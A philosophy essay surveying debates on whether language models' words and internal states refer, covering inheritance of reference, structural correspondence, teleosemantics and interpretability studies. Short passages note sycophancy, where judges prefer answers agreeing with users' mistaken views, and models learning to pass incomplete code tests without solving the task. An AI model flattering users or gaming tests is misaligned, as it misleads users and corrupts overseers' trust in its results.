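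Green reaches a conclusion like Koch's with a different argument. The philosopher J. L. Austin defined a phatic act as uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. An English speaker might say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The words keep their Swahili meanings, so the speaker can say something true without knowing what it is. By contrast, dust that settled in the shape of that sentence would contain no words. Because models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words, including "not" and "every" as well as names, have their usual meanings.

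However, sensitivity to grammar seems too weak for this. Austin's definition requires a speaker to utter the words *as* belonging to a language, and it is unclear what that means for a system without intentions. The best answer is probably that a model's Swahili words belong to Swahili because they come from Swahili text. If so, Green's argument also depends on inheritance.

### Public language and dominant sources

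In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks philosophers have mostly judged models by theories of how thoughts come to be about things, when they should have used theories of how words do. A pre-trained model may fail the tests for thoughts, but what a word is about can depend on a language that already exists. Gareth Evans, for example, distinguished a name's producers, whose dealings with the person or thing named keep the name tied to it, from people who merely use the name. Grindrod argues that a model cannot be a producer but can still use names meaningfully, and he draws a similar conclusion from Ruth Millikan's theory of language.

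This makes the idea of belonging to a speech community more precise, since a model could have one role in a naming practice without the other. Almost everyone alive today merely uses the name "Peano". A critic can still object that Evans was describing people, who have thoughts and intentions even when they use names they have only heard.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to remove that obstacle in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* by taking theories of human reference and stripping out whatever is peculiar to humans. One such theory, also Evans's, is that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. If most of what I associate with "Obama" came from Obama, however indirectly, the name refers to him even if the information is false. Cappelen and Dever extend this to systems that receive their information in training. Koch sketches a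 similar version in which a model's "information" about a name is statistical data about the words around it.

The dominant-source theory may give the wrong referent in Luke's case. All he associates with "Peano" is the proof of incompleteness, and the source of that information is arguably Gödel, who produced the proof. Kripke's account correctly implies that Luke refers to Peano, because his use of the name traces back to Peano through a chain of speakers.

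Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different problem. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text containing the name is about a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule that gives each name one permanent referent. A rule about particular uses can avoid it, because the model gets the customer's name from his own records and is using information that comes from him. They also object that an effect does not normally represent its cause. Tree rings, for example, do not refer to the drought that caused them. But people who wrote "Muhammad" were already referring to someone, so a theory of inheritance has to explain only how that reference survives training.

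### Libraries and photocopiers

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider how the referential theory could survive if a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions and merely transmits what people have written, as a library does. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on the reference of the original. This account is difficult to apply to models because they often write sentences that nobody has written before.

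Lederman and Mahowald approach the difficulty through simpler programs. One program picks single words at random from its training text and copies them. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, just as it would in a photocopy. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. Another program takes an existing sentence and swaps its names for others. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new, but still meaningful, because the name comes from people who used it for Plato and the structure comes from a meaningful sentence.

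A language model's words must also fit together in a way that makes sense. Grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that sentences must be intelligible, meaning that someone could understand them in line with the conventions of the language. Their rough test is whether a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text and one trained on gibberish produces gibberish. Current models seem to pass. False sentences can be intelligible, so a model that gets Shakespeare's date of birth wrong is still writing about Shakespeare.

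This version of inheritance requires the least of the model. Koch has to find a substitute for the intention Kripke requires of speakers, whereas a photocopier needs neither the intention nor a substitute. This version also narrows the disagreement, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have the meaning of the original, but deny that a model preserves meaning when it recombines its training text.

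### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the comparison with libraries. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had called him that before, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

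Perhaps some other person's intentions give the new name its referent. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find a difficulty with each:

| Whose intentions | Why they might be enough | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers in post-training | They push the model towards human goals | Models without this training could probably coin names too |
| Developers | The maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, even one nobody has thought of | A team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
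| The person who writes the prompt | That person intends the name to stand for whoever the text describes | A program could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | Reading the name this way gives the reader knowledge, as Cappelen and Dever propose | A frog that croaks "rain" only before rain would be using an English word |

The problem disappears if models have intentions of their own. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well, meaning that the resulting predictions are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to work out. A desire to fall does not explain an apple's fall well, because we cannot tell when the apple will have that desire. But a model that has just read that Lu is a professor of French history may say that Lu teaches students and reads French, and the easiest way to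 predict this is to suppose that the model believes what it has read. Lederman and Mahowald regard coined names as some evidence that models have such attitudes, and stress that interpretationism does not require consciousness.

Lederman and Mahowald's judgement about "Marion Starlight" is less secure than their judgement about photocopies. If the other words in the passage have inherited their reference, the passage may describe Robespierre, much as Leverrier's description picked out Neptune. A reader who then uses the name for that man gives it a referent, but it is not obvious that the name had one before. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that a model's old names refer and its new ones do not. This limit matters little here, because nearly everything a model writes about the world uses words that people already had. But if interpretationists are right about models,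 models may have the intentions that Kripke required.

### Fixing a referent and passing it on

Ostertag's other objection is that history cannot explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. If John has untreated syphilis and José does not, this explains why John developed paresis and José did not. But only about one untreated patient in ten develops paresis, so it does not explain why John developed it and another untreated patient did not. Similarly, history can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because XYZ has no place in the word's history, but oxygen has a place in it just as H2O does. Ostertag concludes that a word's history does not ground its reference, and that this history therefore gives no reason to think that models' words refer.

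The objection concerns how "water" first got its referent, which would need explaining even if nobody had built a language model. Suppose early speakers intended the word for the liquid they drank. Then the word already stood for water, not oxygen, when later writers used it, and it still stands for water when a model inherits its reference from them. The relevant history must include those early speakers' intentions, so it is richer than the bare causal history that Ostertag criticises. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, because their reply to the argument from form allows that some people in the chain had intentions. Kripke's condition on the person who receives the name is a more serious obstacle.

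### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' outputs mean nothing. In their main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks the object is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say her statement is false. Her word must then have referred to the animal, even though her hearers naturally took it to mean the sports equipment, and this seems to be because of what she intended.

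Many other expressions raise the same issue. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" leaves open which woman was wearing the glasses and whose they were. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old only if the speaker is comparing him with children his age. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise the point, arguing that because any string could have any meaning in some possible language, a speaker's attitudes must determine even which language the speaker is using.

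The intentions they have in mind need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she counts as intending the animal because the first concept explains why she said "bat". They argue that a model has nothing comparable because it encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever thing the word stands for.

That is true only of the fixed vector with which "bat" enters the model. As with "bank", the later layers compute new vectors that depend on the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen address a similar worry about "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could be the fruit or the bird. They cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, which found that BERT's contextual vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. They also suggest that one could check the probabilities of other words without looking inside the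 model. If the model would also have been likely to write the name of another bird, "kiwi" probably stands for the bird.

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples illustrates the mistake. A user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. But the model computes its contextual vector for "bat" from text that includes the question about flying mammals.

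Contextual vectors do not always show which sense of a word is meant. If the whole text is "A bat is stuck in the window," nothing indicates which kind of bat is stuck, and the model will compute the same vectors whichever kind is meant. A model that generates text also computes its vector for "bat" before it has written the rest of the sentence, so later words can affect only later vectors. And grouping the animal uses of "bat" in a cluster does not by itself connect the cluster with animals.

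On the inheritance view, the history of "bat" supplies two possible referents, and the context only has to select one of them. When nothing selects one, the output is ambiguous. Green accepts this for "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate unless something in the context, such as a mention of the doctrine of four causes, settles it. This is a reason to call some of a model's sentences ambiguous, but not to call "Peano was Italian" meaningless. To reach that conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their general claim that no string belongs to a language unless its producer has the right attitudes. The photocopier is a counterexample to that claim unless the attitudes of the original author count. If they do, the attitudes of the people who wrote a model's training text might count for its output too.

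Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply the apparent meaning of a model's text. A reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote it and picks the interpretation most likely to add to the reader's knowledge. They call the result ersatz meaning, and they would say that an ant's trail spelling out the sentence about the bat has it too. But a reader who trusted such trails would be right only by luck, while one who asks a good chatbot about flying mammals will usually learn something true. The obvious explanation is that people used "bat" for bats when they wrote the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and still deny that the model's word refers, just as the frog's croak is informative without being English. But the reader would then be relying on a real connection between the model's words and bats.

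### English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's last argument uses an imaginary language called English*, which has the same words and grammar as English but gives the words very different meanings. If people had written the training text in English*, with every statistical pattern unchanged, the model would have ended up with the same parameters and produced the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive only to patterns that happen to go with intelligibility, whereas Lederman and Mahowald claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility itself.

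The example does not test that claim, because the two training texts differ only in what they mean. Both are intelligible, since speakers of English* understand their own texts.

A process can pass on meaning without being sensitive to what the words mean, as a photocopier does. If someone copies a page of English and then an identical page of English*, the machine does exactly the same thing both times and the copies look the same, yet by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account each copy has the meaning of its original. Similarly, Oscar and his double on Twin Earth are internally identical but refer to different liquids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that Oscar has intentions and that a photocopier composes nothing new. Both points are fair, but they return to the arguments about intentions and recombination, which English* does not strengthen.

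The example does establish that a model's internal workings alone cannot determine what its words refer to. Grindrod makes the related point that a model could probably learn to continue text just as impressively in an artificial language whose expressions mean nothing. So anyone who thinks that a model's "apples" refers to apples has to appeal to something outside the model, such as the people who wrote about apples.

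### What inheritance would mean for Barenholtz's argument

Barenholtz argues that the models use words competently although they have no access to what the words are supposed to stand for. If the models' words inherit reference from human speakers, the models do have a kind of access, through the history of the words. A model that writes "Apples are fruits" would then be referring to apples without ever having perceived one, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one. Its competence would be evidence against Russell's principle of acquaintance, but it could not show that language works without reference, because the model's words would refer.

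Barenholtz could say that inherited reference makes no difference, since a model trained on English* would write exactly the same things. But Luke, too, could have read the same article and sent the same message if his town had always used "Peano" for someone else. The name's referent did not cause him to type it. But the referent does determine whose life we would have to look into to check whether his message is true, and we would have to look into Peano's life to check a model's sentence about Peano as well.

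If inheritance fails because models lack the necessary intentions, that gives Barenholtz's argument very little support. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's words don't refer, because the model lacks intentions that they think ordinary speakers have. Ostertag doubts that models have such intentions. None of the three doubts that people's words refer, as Sita's word "bat" refers to bats.

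## Whether a model's internal states can refer

A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although nothing inside the photocopier is about him. If a model's words likewise inherit their reference from human speakers, the vectors inside the model could be about nothing. But some philosophers and computer scientists think the vectors can refer in their own right, so that a text-only model could have states about apples even if nobody read its output. The model itself would then have a kind of access to apples, which Barenholtz's second premise denies.

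### Matching words to things by their layout

Søgaard relies on how the vectors are arranged. Dogs are more like wolves than like canaries. If the vector for "dog" is also closer to the one for "wolf" than to the one for "canary", then distances between vectors match similarities between animals, even though the vector for "dog" does not itself resemble a dog. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. On Søgaard's view, a close enough correspondence can suffice for reference, without anyone pointing to anything.

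Suppose someone has four unfamiliar colour words and four cards, coloured red, yellow, green and blue. The hues are evenly spaced around a circle in that order, so each is 90° from two neighbours and 180° from the one opposite. The words' vectors have the same pattern. Any of the four words can go with red, the word farthest from it must then go with green, and the remaining two can go with yellow and blue in either order. So 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible pairings preserve all the similarities, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which of them is correct.

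Now suppose the hues are at 0°, 40°, 120° and 230°. The six distances between them, taking the shorter way round, are 40°, 80°, 110°, 120°, 130° and 170°. If the same six distances hold between the words, the two closest words must go with the cards at 0° and 40°, and the two words that are 80° apart must go with the cards at 40° and 120°. The word in both pairs therefore names the card at 40°. Its partners in the two pairs name the cards at 0° and 120°, and the remaining word names the card at 230°, so only one pairing of words with cards is possible.

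Real vocabularies are also uneven, so this approach may work. Søgaard's best evidence comes from programs that compile bilingual dictionaries without any translated text. One network learns to move the English vectors onto the French ones, while a second learns to distinguish the moved vectors from real French vectors. Each improves by competing with the other. When the second network can no longer tell them apart, "apple" should lie near "pomme". Søgaard argues that this alignment would be impossible if the vectors contained only information about grammar and inference.

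But "pomme" is itself a word, so the dictionaries show only that two languages have similar layouts. Researchers have also aligned language models with vision models, using very few known pairs of words and images. Søgaard calls a match with another representation of the world, such as a vision model's, "weak" referential semantics, and distinguishes it from a "strong" kind that connects to the world itself. The evidence supports only the weak kind. Using this match to show that a language model's states refer to apples would also require explaining why the vision model's states are about apples.

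### Why a unique match is not enough

Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the truth values of all the sentences in a language do not determine what its words refer to. Suppose we swap the referents of "Peano" and "Dedekind", and adjust "was Italian" so that it applies to Dedekind and to every Italian except Peano. "Peano was Italian" is still true, because "Peano" now refers to Dedekind and the adjusted predicate applies to him. "Dedekind was Italian" is still false. The same method works for any rearrangement π of the things in the world. If each name refers to π(x) instead of x, and each predicate applies to π(x) exactly when it used to apply to x, the changes cancel out and every sentence keeps its truth value.

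Languages like English* can be constructed this way, so a model could not learn which man "Peano" refers to even from a text that contained every true sentence.

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related objection to Russell in 1928. Russell had suggested that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that this tells us almost nothing except how many things there are, because any collection with enough members has some relation with the required structure. Let R be a relation among vectors, and let f be any pairing that gives each word its own thing. We can then define a relation S among the things:

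S(f(a), f(b)) if and only if R(a, b)

The pairing now preserves the structure by definition. With invented relations, the four unevenly spaced words match the four cards in all 24 orders, and match four vegetables just as well. The example had a unique solution only because it compared the cards by hue.

The usual reply is that only natural relations count. David Lewis argued in 1984 that some properties and relations are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that an interpretation of a language is better if it assigns natural ones to the words. The property of being either Dedekind or an Italian other than Peano is a poor candidate. Putnam had already objected that any condition on reference is just another sentence whose words could be reinterpreted. Lewis answered that the interpretation has to satisfy the condition itself, whether or not anyone states it.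 That seems right, since otherwise no one could state a theory of reference.

Naturalness helps less with colour, however. Very different mixtures of light can look the same shade of yellow to people, so similarity of hue depends more on human vision than on the physics of light. Two natural relations can also share a structure, as force and voltage do in f = m·a and V = I·R. A larger vocabulary might distinguish such relations, but nobody has shown that it always would.

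Søgaard answers Newman partly by pointing out that the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance, so it cannot be invented to suit the match. This fixes R but not S, and Newman's objection was about S. Søgaard adds that a model's picture of the world by definition consists of relations that people can interpret, such as distance in time or space. This rules out the vegetables, but only by relying on relations that people have already picked out.

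### Structure that does some work

Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a correspondence can make something a representation only if the system uses that correspondence. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain each become active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. According to several models of navigation, a rat can find the shortest way to its goal by running through this network before it moves. The network works as a map because the rat's success depends on how well the network's layout matches the surroundings.

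Williams describes two other ways to explain a match in language models. It may be a coincidence, or the vectors may match the world only because they match patterns in text, and those patterns may explain the model's performance. For instance, a model's vectors for French towns might resemble a map of France because people mention neighbouring towns together. If the model's task is to continue text, the way people write about the towns explains its success, but if the task is to tell a traveller the way to Lyon, the explanation has to include Lyon's location. Williams leaves open the possibility that text-only models represent the world in this way.

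Søgaard thinks they already meet the requirement. Models use the geometry of their vectors to draw analogies, and models whose geometry matches the world better also tend to perform better. The second finding is only a correlation, and better training could improve both the match and the performance. Neither finding shows whether the task concerns text or the world.

### Information and function

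According to teleosemantics, an internal state's function depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping. Cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly passes, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Frogs whose cells fired at flies ate better and left more offspring, so the cells have the function of signalling flies. If they fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as a fly. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it wasn't selected to carry that information.

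Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this theory to what they call the vector grounding problem: how a vector inside a neural network could be about something in the world without relying on a person to interpret it. They set two conditions:

- Information: the internal state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- Selection: evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information and the system could use it.

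They do not claim that a model meeting both conditions understands anything. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information condition is the easier one to meet, because people who dealt with the world wrote the training text. Even word order can reflect what happened, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. Williams is less confident, because people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That objection is good if the information is supposed to be about the writer's surroundings, but it matters less for general facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms, which people write about wherever they are.

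Selection is harder to establish, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this immediate function from a further function that a state may acquire by serving it, and they look for the further function first in post-training. In their example, people compare pairs of answers and always choose the one that is more accurate. Developers then adjust the model by a method called direct preference optimisation. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the method reduces

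−log σ(β [log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The adjustment makes accurate answers more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the adjustment keeps internal states because they carry information about the facts, and so gives those states the function of carrying that information. The model can still make mistakes, as the frog does when it strikes at a pellet.

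### Truth or approval

The formula has no term for the facts, which can affect training only through the judges' choices. Suppose the judges share the popular belief that Napoleon was unusually short. They will prefer an answer that calls him short, although he was about average height for a Frenchman of his time. If the judges are right about nine questions in ten, a state that tracks the facts leads to the preferred answer nine times in ten, while a state that tracks the judges' beliefs does so every time. Random mistakes would not matter much, because a model could not learn to predict them, but shared misconceptions are predictable and common in text.

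Judges may also reward things other than accuracy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that people sometimes preferred convincingly written answers that agreed with a user's mistaken view over correct ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the judges in their example don't do this.

Training by human judges may still select for tracking the world. Handlers reward a sniffer dog for finding explosives that they have hidden, and its alert can have the function of indicating explosives even though a person gives the reward. Some dogs may instead learn to read the handler's posture, which can be tested by having someone else hide the explosives without telling the handler. A similar test for a language model would examine whether its internal states match the facts or the judges' answers on questions that the judges got wrong. The result could differ from one subject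 to another.

Even if the model's internal states turned out to follow the judges, they would be about more than text, because they would track the judges' beliefs about Napoleon, which are part of the world. The states would then refer, but to those beliefs rather than to Napoleon himself.

### Answers that a program checks

Automatic checks make this problem smaller. If a model writes a program to count the days in a month, and the program returns 28 for February 2024, a leap year, the test fails whatever anyone thinks of the code. A state that helps the model predict how programs behave will survive training because programs do behave as it predicts. The tests can still be incomplete, and a model may learn to pass them without solving the task. But running the program is an event in the world, and its result can affect training without anyone describing it first.

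This kind of success does not extend to every word the model uses. Suppose the model has to work out how many apples are left when Ann has seven and eats two. A checker will accept "five", and would accept the same answer if the problem were about pears. Its scores therefore don't train the model to distinguish apples from pears. They could help select the model's states about quantities, but not its states about fruit.

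A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Whether such checking could make a model's symbols refer to numbers depends partly on what numbers are. Some philosophers of mathematics hold that a number is only a position in a structure. If they are right, having the right structure may be enough for a model's symbols to refer to numbers. This would greatly weaken the objection that a learner knows how "4" is related to other numerals but not what it stands for. The same reasoning does not apply to "apple", because apples are not positions in a structure.

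### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pre-training can sometimes be enough for a model's internal states to refer. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network too small to memorise all the descriptions can save space by tracking the situation and predicting the likely words from it.

Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal vectors that recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they altered a vector so that an opponent's piece counted as the player's own, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network was therefore using its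 record of the board to predict moves.

This is strong evidence that predicting sequences can produce an internal model of a situation. It is weaker evidence of reference to things outside text, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. A sceptic can say that the network represents a complicated property of the list. Much of its training also used games that a program generated by choosing random legal moves, so those games had no physical board to represent. Ordinary text does not determine the facts it describes. A newspaper can report that a bridge is open when it has collapsed, and a model trained only on that newspaper has no other source from which to correct the error. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case and expect pre-training to produce reference only in limited areas.

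They also suggest that when a prompt contains a few examples of a task, as in Patel and Pavlick's experiment with colours, the model may briefly favour internal states that suit the task, without any change to its parameters. That looks more like using an ability than acquiring one, and it is unclear whether such a brief process counts as selection.

### Images, bodies and tools

A camera or a robot's body might seem the obvious way to connect a model with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither is necessary, since post-training can do the job with text, and that neither is sufficient, since what matters is whether training selected the model's states for tracking things. They compare several systems:

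| System | What it adds to text | What its training rewards | Does this add reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Photographs | Matching photographs with their captions | Doubtful |
| SayCan | A robot's body | Nothing the robot does affects the language model's training | No |
| RT-2 | Camera images and control of a robot | Choosing movements that achieve a goal | Plausibly |

In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps, and a separate system carries them out. The language model does not change if the robot drops an apple, so SayCan is a convincing example of a body that adds nothing to what a model's internal states are about.

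Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on CLIP is harder to defend. They say its training sets no standard of success except matching. Yet they think next-token prediction can favour states that track the situation behind the text, even though its only standard is getting the next token right. A photograph of a dog on a beach matches the caption "a dog on a beach" because there was a dog on the beach, so a network trained to match images with captions could also save space by tracking dogs. If the argument works for Othello-GPT, it should have some force for CLIP.

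In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting systems are now those whose training connects perception, action and success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. They also discuss language models that use tools. A search engine mostly supplies more text, whereas a thermometer gives a reading that changes with the weather. The reasoning about SayCan implies that connecting a thermometer does not by itself change what the model's states are for. Training would have to reward the model for using the readings successfully. Even then, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the model, the tool or the whole arrangement represents the weather.

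### Identical models with different histories

If reference depends on history, two identical models can differ in what their states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to equal those of a trained chatbot. It would produce the same answers, but in their view its states would not be about anything, because no training process had selected them.

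Suppose a pre-trained model is already so good that post-training leaves every parameter unchanged. If only post-trained models can refer, the post-trained model's states refer and the original's do not, although the two files are identical. If people copied both files and shared them online, some of the copies would refer and others would not. Søgaard finds such results absurd.

The result is strange, but Oscar and his double on Twin Earth are also internally identical and refer to different liquids. Anyone who accepts that example cannot reject the conclusion about the copies just because the files are the same. Søgaard's example still raises a problem, because it is doubtful that post-training that changes nothing has selected anything. Grindrod similarly objects that a fairly minor stage of training should not decide whether a model has meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they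 are explaining what makes a state about something, not what makes a model impressive. Simple animals can have states that represent things without doing anything impressive.

History cannot be the whole explanation either. Søgaard describes two models that learn from the same text but start from different random parameters. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has connected slamming with doors and the other because it has connected Benny with doors. The text links both models to the world in the same way, so we could find the difference only by examining the networks.

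### Looking inside the model

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that we should study language models' internal representations and processing to decide whether the models can tell us about human language. Scores on language tests cannot settle this, because different mechanisms can produce the same score. Pavlick thinks existing findings already make it premature to dismiss the models because they supposedly lack symbols or grounding.

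Examining a model's internal states is the right way to settle several of the disputes about reference. Researchers can change a state to find out whether the model uses it, and they can check whether the state tracks the facts or the judges' verdicts. But no examination will distinguish a trained chatbot from an accidental duplicate of it. If that difference matters, researchers also need to know how each model came about.

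Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues against looking for a single link between a word and a thing. A person who refers to Paris can recognise descriptions of it, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and accept corrections about it. Rhee calls this collection of abilities a referential profile, and proposes that a model can have a derivative version, acquired from human writing and spread over many vectors and parameters.

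Training on a single token shows why the profile would be spread out. Let p_v be the probability that the model gives to token v, and let t_v be 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other. The loss, which training reduces, changes with the model's score z_v for each token as follows:

∂loss/∂z_v = p_v − t_v

Suppose that after "Paris," a model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.2, and the text continues with "Texas". The gradient of the loss is −0.8 for the score of "Texas" and 0.7 for the score of "France", so training raises the first score and lowers the second. It also slightly lowers the score of every other token. Training makes these changes by adjusting parameters that the model also uses for other words, so no single number or vector contains everything it has learned about Paris.

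As evidence, Rhee cites a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in their model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a high strength, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet also takes images, so a study of BERT by Damai Dai and colleagues is more relevant to models that learn from text alone. They found units associated with particular facts, such as which city is a country's capital, across different wordings. Suppressing or strengthening these units changed how readily BERT expressed the fact.

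These experiments show that a model can group many ways of talking about one thing, and that this grouping affects what it writes. They do not show that the grouping determines what the words refer to. Luke's profile for "Peano" consists of one belief, which is false of Peano and true of Gödel, but he still refers to Peano. Rhee accepts that a chain of earlier uses keeps a word connected to its referent, and appeals to the profile to explain how a model uses the word in context. That makes the proposal plausible, but it also means that most of the reference comes from the chain.

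Internal states may also refer to things for which people have no word. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model's history is so unusual that its states may not correspond to human concepts. One state might track whatever people describe as fresh, including apples, air and ideas. The model's word "apple" could then refer to apples because of how people use the word, even if no single state of the model did.

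### Whether grounding requires living experience

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that this approach looks for grounding in the wrong place. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites a preprint from February 2026.) A cat chasing a mouse is connected to the mouse before any words or representations are involved. A child meets cats in the same way before learning a word for them. On this view, living creatures achieve grounding through experience, and language is coordinated with it afterwards.

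Cojocariu therefore thinks that teleosemantics works for the frog but not for the model. The world itself selects among frogs, because those that miss flies go hungry. A language model learns from text, and its standard of accuracy comes from human judges who read more text. The judges are grounded, but the model receives only their scores. The frog's cells also stop responding when the fly leaves, whereas a model's parameters don't change when a fire goes out.

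The point about judges fairly describes training on preferences and adds to the doubt about whether such training selects for truth or approval, but it applies less well to training on whether code runs or fails. The contrast between the frog and the model would also imply that a historian's thoughts are not about Napoleon, since they do not change with anything Napoleon does now. Selection also does not always work through the survival of the animal that has the state. A worker bee rarely reproduces, but its dance can represent the direction of flowers because such dances helped earlier colonies to thrive.

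Cojocariu compares the model's states to pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the layout of the scene and has the right causal history but, according to Cojocariu, does not refer to the cat. The photograph is still of that cat, though it may not refer to it in a strict sense, and an owner could use it to show which cat is missing. Cojocariu also says that a map copied from other maps preserves the geography without anyone visiting the terrain. The copy is still a map of that terrain, and it can be wrong about where a river runs. These examples are good evidence that corresponding to something is different from experiencing it, but they do not show that being about something requires experience.

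A better example is a language model that settlers take to Mars. "Outside" soon means somewhere deadly, and the settlers start to talk about it differently. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. A text-only model can therefore give very bad advice when the world changes before the text does. If its training had also depended on readings from a pressure gauge and on whether its advice kept people alive, the model could learn to stop making the suggestion before anyone wrote about the danger. It would still be ungrounded by Cojocariu's standard, since it would have no experience of Mars, but some of its states would carry information about the air outside, and training would have kept them for that reason.
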